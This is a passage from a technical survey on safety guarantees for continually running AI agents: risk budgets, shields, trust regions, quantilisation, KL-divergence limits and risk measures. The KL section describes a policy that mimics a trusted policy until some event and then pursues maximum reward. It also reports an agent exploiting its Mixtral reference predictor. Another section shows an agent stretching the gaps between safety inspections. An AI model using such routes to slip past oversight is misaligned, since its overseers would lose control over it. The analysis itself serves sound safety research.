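The theorems on asking for help assume that unfamiliar situations become rarer, but Behdin and colleagues expect deployed agents to keep meeting new ones. The similarity assumption allows for situations that never repeat exactly, as long as later ones are close to earlier ones. But the 2025 paper's bound on the number of questions also grows with the nth power of the distance between the most different situations. For n = 1, the bound still guarantees that the agent asks for help on a falling share of steps if that distance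 grows more slowly than T^(1/4). For n = 10, the distance must grow more slowly than T^(1/220), which is only about 1.06 after a million steps.

Developers could measure this by recording how often an agent finds its situation unfamiliar over months of real work. If the share fell from 10% at 10,000 steps to 5% at a million, it would match the theorem's rate for n of about 2.3, and at that rate it would reach 1% after about 44 billion steps. If the share levels off instead, the agent will need help for as long as it runs.

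A falling share would be reassuring only if the agent still notices the situations where it should ask for help. The theorems assume that similarity can be measured perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. Testers could put an agent in simulated situations that contain an unfamiliar, irreversible action and count how often it acts without asking. Showing with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in a million such situations would take about three million trials without a failure. Testers would need to check the mentors separately, for example by having other experts review a sample of the mentors' answers for irreversible mistakes.

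The supply of mentors may be the tightest limit. If an agent handled as many requests a day as Cursor Tab and asked people about only 0.01% of them, it would send them 40,000 questions a day. In high-stakes work, it would have to wait for each answer before it could safely continue.

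## Safety limits set per episode and over a lifetime

Even a well-supervised agent carries a small risk of disaster on each run, and in a task that never ends, these risks keep adding up. If each run independently has a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% over 1,000 runs and nearly 100% over 10,000.

These figures depend on the runs being independent. Suppose instead that one system in 1,000 has a flaw that causes a disaster in every run, and the rest are safe. A single run of a randomly chosen system still has a 0.1% risk of disaster, but the risk over 10,000 runs of that system is also 0.1%. Whether or not the runs are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is never more than the sum of the risks of the individual runs. An operator can therefore keep the total risk of 10,000 runs below 1% by keeping the risk of each run below one in a million.

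An endless task has no equal share to hand out, so the risks have to shrink. If pₜ is the risk at step t for an agent that has had no disaster so far, its chance of never having one is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

As long as no single step makes disaster certain, this product is above zero exactly when the risks add up to a finite total.

| Risk at step t | Chance of disaster within a million steps | Chance of disaster ever |
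|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.001/t | 1.4% | 100% |
| 0.001/t² | 0.16% | 0.16% |

The schedule in the middle row fails in theory, but the chance of disaster would take about 10³⁰¹ steps to reach 50%, so the failure doesn't matter in practice. The schedule in the last row gives a true lifetime guarantee, but by step 1,000 the permitted risk is one in a billion, far too small to confirm by testing. A system with a part that breaks at a constant rate can't meet either of these shrinking limits. Operators can more realistically limit the total risk for a fixed period, such as five years, and then decide whether to renew the limit, though the totals for successive periods also add up.

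### What each kind of limit allows

Researchers usually express a safety limit through a second signal, the cost, which the agent has to keep low while it maximises reward. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, work with the long-run average cost:

lim (1/T) E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T] ≤ ℓ, as T grows without bound

Here Cₜ is the cost at step t and ℓ is the limit. Other limits apply to a different total or to single steps:

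| Limit | What it still allows in an endless task |
|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode | The same cost again in every episode |
| Discounted cost from the start | Almost any harm that comes late enough |
| Long-run average cost | Steady minor harm, and any single catastrophe |
| Chance of ever failing | Failure with at most the stated probability |
| Rule for every step | No violations |

A per-episode budget resets at the start of each episode. A robot allowed ten minor collisions per shift could cause ten just before the shift changes and ten just after, without exceeding its budget. In a continuing task, designers can prevent this by applying the budget to every period of a given length, whenever it starts. The total allowed over the robot's lifetime still grows in proportion to time.

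Agnihotri and colleagues warn that discounting the cost favours policies that are safe only in the short term, because discounting gives less weight to late costs, as it does to late penalties.

An average-cost limit gives early and late harm the same weight, so it suits harms that recur, such as wear or emissions. With a cost of 1 per collision and a limit of 0.001, the agent may collide once every 1,000 steps forever. The limit is useless against a single catastrophe, because any finite one-time cost averages to zero over an endless task.

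### Rules that hold at every step

"Never hit the wall" is a safety specification in the formal sense used in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026). An agent that breaks such a rule does so within a finite time, and nothing it does later can repair the violation.

A shield enforces such a rule by blocking actions that break it immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a cart can raise or lower its speed by 1 metre per step before each move. If its speed is 4 and it is 5 metres from a wall, a crash is inevitable. Even with full braking, it travels 3 metres, then 2, and then hits the wall on the third step.

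To find such states in advance, the shield's designers work backwards:

- They start with all the states that don't break the rule.
- They remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the set.
- They repeat this until there is nothing left to remove.

In the example, the first round removes the state with a speed of 2 and no distance left, the second removes the one with a speed of 3 and 2 metres left, and the third removes the one with a speed of 4 and 5 metres left. The process has to stop because there are finitely many states. Every state that remains has at least one action that always leads to another remaining state, and the shield allows only such actions.

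An agent that starts in this set can therefore never leave it. The proof doesn't involve a horizon, a discount factor or a reward, and it doesn't require the agent's learning to converge, so it applies unchanged to continuing tasks and continual learners.

But the proof needs a model that includes every outcome each action could have. If designers leave out a harmful outcome, even a very rare one, the shield may allow an action that leads to it. The model may also become outdated. If the cart's brakes wear, the cart will need more room to stop than the shield allows. Designers can plan for the weakest brakes the cart will ever have, but then the shield blocks useful actions from the first day. They can also update the model during deployment, though by then the cart may be in a state that the new model classes as hopeless.

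Blocking can also prevent learning, as in Jiang's experiments, where shields built on mistaken advice kept agents from finding better policies. Working backwards requires a list of states, which nobody has for an agent that works on the open internet. A shield also doesn't guarantee useful work, since a cart that never moves obeys the rule.

### How much harm an update can do

A shield limits actions, but developers can also limit how far each round of training changes the policy. The standard theory comes from a 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues on trust regions, which are limits on how far a policy may move in one update. Before an update, developers have data only from the old policy. They estimate how well the new one will do by assuming that it will visit the same states. The new policy's discounted value can fall short of this estimate by at most

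4γAD²/(1−γ)²

D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. A is the largest advantage, which is how much a single action can gain or lose in future reward compared with the old policy's usual behaviour. Multiplying the bound by 1−γ converts it to a loss per step. With A = 1 and D = 0.01, it gives:

| γ | Largest shortfall per step |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0036 |
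| 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 0.4 |
| 0.9999 | 4 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1 per step, so the last row guarantees nothing. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, prove that the guaranteed change per step goes to minus infinity as γ approaches 1. The bound must cover the case where an unusual action sends the agent into unfamiliar states for the rest of its effective horizon, which grows without limit.

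Their replacement for average reward depends on how quickly the agent can get around its environment. Kemeny's constant, κ, is the average number of steps a policy needs to reach a state picked at random, with each state weighted by the policy's long-run share of time there. It is the same from every starting state. If κ* is the largest value for any policy, then

shift in long-run shares of time ≤ (κ* − 1) × average change in the policy

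The new average reward can differ from the estimate by at most twice the right-hand side times the largest average-reward advantage.

For example, a world might have two states, X and Y. In both, the action "stay" moves the agent to the other state 1% of the time, and "go" does so 50% of the time. An agent that always chooses "stay" spends half its time in each state. Suppose an update makes it choose "go" on 2% of its steps in X. Averaged over both states, the policy has changed by only 1%, but the share of time in X falls from 50% to about 34%. Here κ* is 51, so the theorem allows a shift of up to 50 percentage points, compared with the actual shift of about 16.

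If "stay" never slipped, the same small update would eventually move an agent from X to Y for good, and κ* would be infinite. Zhang and Ross exclude such worlds by assuming that an agent can reach every state from every other under any policy, so their bound doesn't cover worlds with traps.

Agnihotri and colleagues add a cost limit in their algorithm, ACPO. Each update maximises the estimated average reward while keeping the estimated average cost within its limit and the change in the policy small. A theorem bounds how far the true cost can exceed the limit. Its proof replaces Zhang and Ross's multiplier, κ* − 1, with a smaller one, but the printed formula for the smaller multiplier seems to be wrong. In the X/Y world, it gives a multiplier of about 7 and so a maximum shift of 7 points, less than half the shift that occurs. Zhang and Ross's multiplier is safer to rely on.

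In simulations, ACPO kept to the cost limit when a four-legged robot had to gather objects, and it earned 41% more average reward than CPO, an older algorithm designed for discounted costs. It exceeded the limit more in the two most complex tasks. Each evaluation covered ten runs of 1,000 steps, so a failure that happens once in 100,000 steps would have had only about a 10% chance of appearing. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents ACPO as the first practical algorithm of its kind.

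The problem near γ = 1 also affects language models. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, point out that developers in effect train these models with γ = 1, because whether a response is correct often becomes clear only at its end. They prove that the classical trust region then contains only the current policy, so it permits no update. Common training methods still limit the step but treat its size as a setting to tune, so the original proof no longer applies.

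For responses of finite length T, researchers can use T in place of the effective horizon. According to *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the classical bound grows with T², so a response 100 times as long has a bound 10,000 times as large. The paper derives tighter bounds and enforces the limit on whole sequences instead of single tokens. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets stricter limits for early tokens, because changing them affects everything that follows, and also caps the total drift so far. In its analysis, the weight on token t is proportional to the number of tokens still to come, T − t, which has no finite value in an endless stream.

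These bounds apply to one update at a time. If each update may lower the average reward by 0.001, a thousand updates may lower it by 1. An idealised version of Zhang and Ross's algorithm avoids this because none of its updates can lower the average reward, but it requires exact knowledge of the environment. Its guarantee also covers only the average reward, which may not reflect what is safe.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

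Drift can't build up across updates if developers always measure it from the same trusted policy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a method of this kind called quantilisation. It is meant for agents whose score leaves out something important, such as a trading agent whose score ignores the harm of a market crash. *When to use quantilization* defines the agent as one that ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

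With q = 0.1, no action is more than ten times as likely as under the trusted policy. If costs are never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most ten times the trusted policy's, even if nobody knows which actions are costly.

The bound is much weaker for a series of choices. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and the trusted policy has a 1% chance of taking each one by accident, independently. Its chance of completing the plan is one in a million. An agent that quantilises each choice could have a 10% chance of taking each step, and so a one in 1,000 chance of completing the plan. The agent could therefore be 10 times as likely as the trusted policy to complete a one-step plan, 1,000 times as likely for three steps and 10ⁿ times as likely for n steps.

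If each choice causes its own harm and the harms add up, the factor stays at 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses a similar assumption to extend quantilisation to long-running tasks, treating the harm as an unknown penalty in the reward function. The resulting policy depends only on the current state, can stay the same over time under ordinary discounting, and has a value that converges as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Quantilisation can therefore work without episodes for harms such as pollution, but not for harmful plans whose individual steps are harmless.

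An agent could also quantilise its whole lifetime, by picking from the best tenth of the lifetimes the trusted policy might produce. The factor would then be 10 however long the lifetime, but the agent would gain very little. Suppose the trusted policy has an independent 50% chance of success at each of 10,000 steps. It averages 5,000 successes, and the best tenth of its lifetimes average about 5,088. Quantilising each step would give 10,000 successes but no useful bound on harm.

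Developers of language models usually limit a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[log(probability under the agent's policy / probability under the trusted policy)]

The average is over what the agent does. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* treats a lifetime as one long episode and points out that its KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A fixed allowance per step therefore grows without limit. An agent with a total of K, measured with natural logarithms, can make an event certain if the trusted policy would cause it with a probability of e^−K. An allowance of 0.01 per step gives:

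| Steps | Total divergence | Rarest event the agent could make certain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 in 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10⁴³ |

A cap on the lifetime total stops this growth, but it has to be very low. With a cap of 1, the agent could still raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 9.5%.

Developers rarely have the trusted policy itself, only a model that predicts it, and a good predictor remains uncertain about what the policy would do in unfamiliar situations. The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable explanation of the trusted person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each program, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event E first happens, then maximises reward. If it is Δ bits longer, the predictor gives it at least 2^−Δ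 times as much weight. Observations from before E don't change that ratio, because both programs make the same predictions until then.

An agent that waits for E and then pursues near-maximum reward therefore has a total divergence of at most about Δ bits, however long it lives. After a little of the new behaviour, the predictor assigns high probability to more of it, so later steps add little divergence. A lifetime cap above Δ does not prevent this behaviour, even if the trusted person would never have acted that way. More training data barely helps, because simple events keep happening for the first time. The complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

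Total variation distance, the measure used in the trust-region bounds, would be a worse measure of closeness than KL divergence. Even if the agent were compared with a perfect copy of the trusted policy, a lifetime limit of 0.01 on total variation distance would let it spend one lifetime in a hundred doing whatever earns the most reward. With the same copy, any finite limit on KL divergence would rule out everything that the trusted policy never does, because the divergence would be infinite.

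The theorem shows that dangerous policies fit within the limit, but not that training would find them. According to the paper, the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the full failure. In its experiments, the language model Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and an agent trained to stay close to Mixtral exploited this, with bad but not catastrophic results. The paper suggests replacing the predictor with one that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but nobody can compute the ideal version, and someone would have to answer the questions.

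### Goals that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate

Another kind of guarantee covers only what the agent does in the long run, so a finite number of mistakes doesn't affect it. Kazemi and colleagues study absolute liveness specifications, which are goals that an agent still meets if any finite stretch of behaviour is added to the beginning. An example is "Keep returning to the charger, forever". Average reward suits these specifications because a finite beginning doesn't change it either.

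Kazemi and colleagues' method attaches an automaton, a small program that tracks progress, and gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever the automaton registers the required progress. This can create a trap even if the environment has none. For the goal "eventually stay in the light for ever, or eventually stay in the dark for ever", the automaton has to commit to one option and can't switch. The method therefore lets the agent reset the automaton, but not the environment, for a penalty. If every policy that keeps resetting does so on at least 1% of steps, a penalty above 100 outweighs any reward the agent could get by resetting for ever.

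With a suitable penalty, an average-reward version of Q-learning provably converges, in a single uninterrupted life, to a policy that meets the goal with the highest possible probability in any communicating environment. The researchers tested 200 combinations of settings for each method in ten small environments, without resets. The new method succeeded with at least some combinations in every environment, while two earlier methods failed with every combination in many of them.

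This guarantees that the agent eventually recovers, but not that it avoids harm. An agent that floods a building every day for a year and then returns to its charger for ever fully meets its goal. Combining the method with a shield would provide both guarantees, but the shield could undermine the convergence proof. If it blocks the only corridor between two rooms, the environment may no longer be communicating, because the agent can't get from one room to the other.

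A safety goal with no deadline can constrain an agent very little. In another of Kazemi and colleagues' examples, one state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent must also keep returning to a state that gives no reward. Suppose the unrewarded state is a safety inspection. An agent that works for k steps between inspections earns an average reward of k/(k+2) per step, which is 0.99 at k = 198. By steadily lengthening the gaps, it can raise its average to 1 and still carry out infinitely many inspections. A designer who needs an inspection at least every 1,000 steps has to specify that limit, which turns the goal into a safety rule that the agent can break at a definite step.

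### Measuring risk without a final outcome

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish a steady small loss from a rare large one if their averages match. Risk measures give more weight to bad outcomes. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction τ of outcomes. In an episodic task, CVaR can apply to the final total, but a continuing task has no final total.

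Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, set two conditions for assessing risk in continual learning. The agent must be able to make the assessment with finite memory, and new observations must keep influencing it. They argue that both standard kinds of risk measure fail:

- A static measure assesses the outcome at a fixed time. If that time is finite, everything later is ignored, and if it is infinite, the agent needs infinite memory.
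- A nested measure builds today's assessment from tomorrow's, tomorrow's from the day after's, and so on. The two must agree on which option is riskier, which Rojas and Lee take to mean that new observations can't change the assessment.

The argument against nested measures isn't convincing. Ordinary expected value is also consistent over time, yet an agent that maximises it can still change its plans when it learns something new. An agent is inconsistent only if it prefers one option today while knowing that it will prefer the other tomorrow, whatever happens.

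Their alternative, an ergodic risk measure, applies CVaR to the long-run distribution of single-step rewards and needs only observations from a recent window of finite length. Suppose a policy usually earns 1 per step but loses 100 on one step in 10,000, while a safer policy always earns 0.9. The risky policy has the higher average reward, about 0.99 per step. But over its worst 1% of steps it averages −0.01, while the safer policy still averages 0.9, so CVaR at that level ranks the safer policy higher.

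Rojas and Lee tested the idea in a world with two states, one with a higher average reward and the other with better worst cases. As they lowered τ during learning, the agent moved from the first state to the second. In another test they kept changing the rewards, and the agent kept finding the state with the higher CVaR. These are very simple tasks. The theory also doesn't cover permanent failures, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other within each environment it faces.

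Assessing single steps also ignores how losses combine. A hundred steps without power may ruin a machine if they come in a row but do no harm if spread over a year, even though the distribution of rewards is the same. A short window can also miss the losses entirely. In the example above, about 37% of 10,000-step windows would contain none, and an agent that relied on one of these would rate the risky policy as the safer one.
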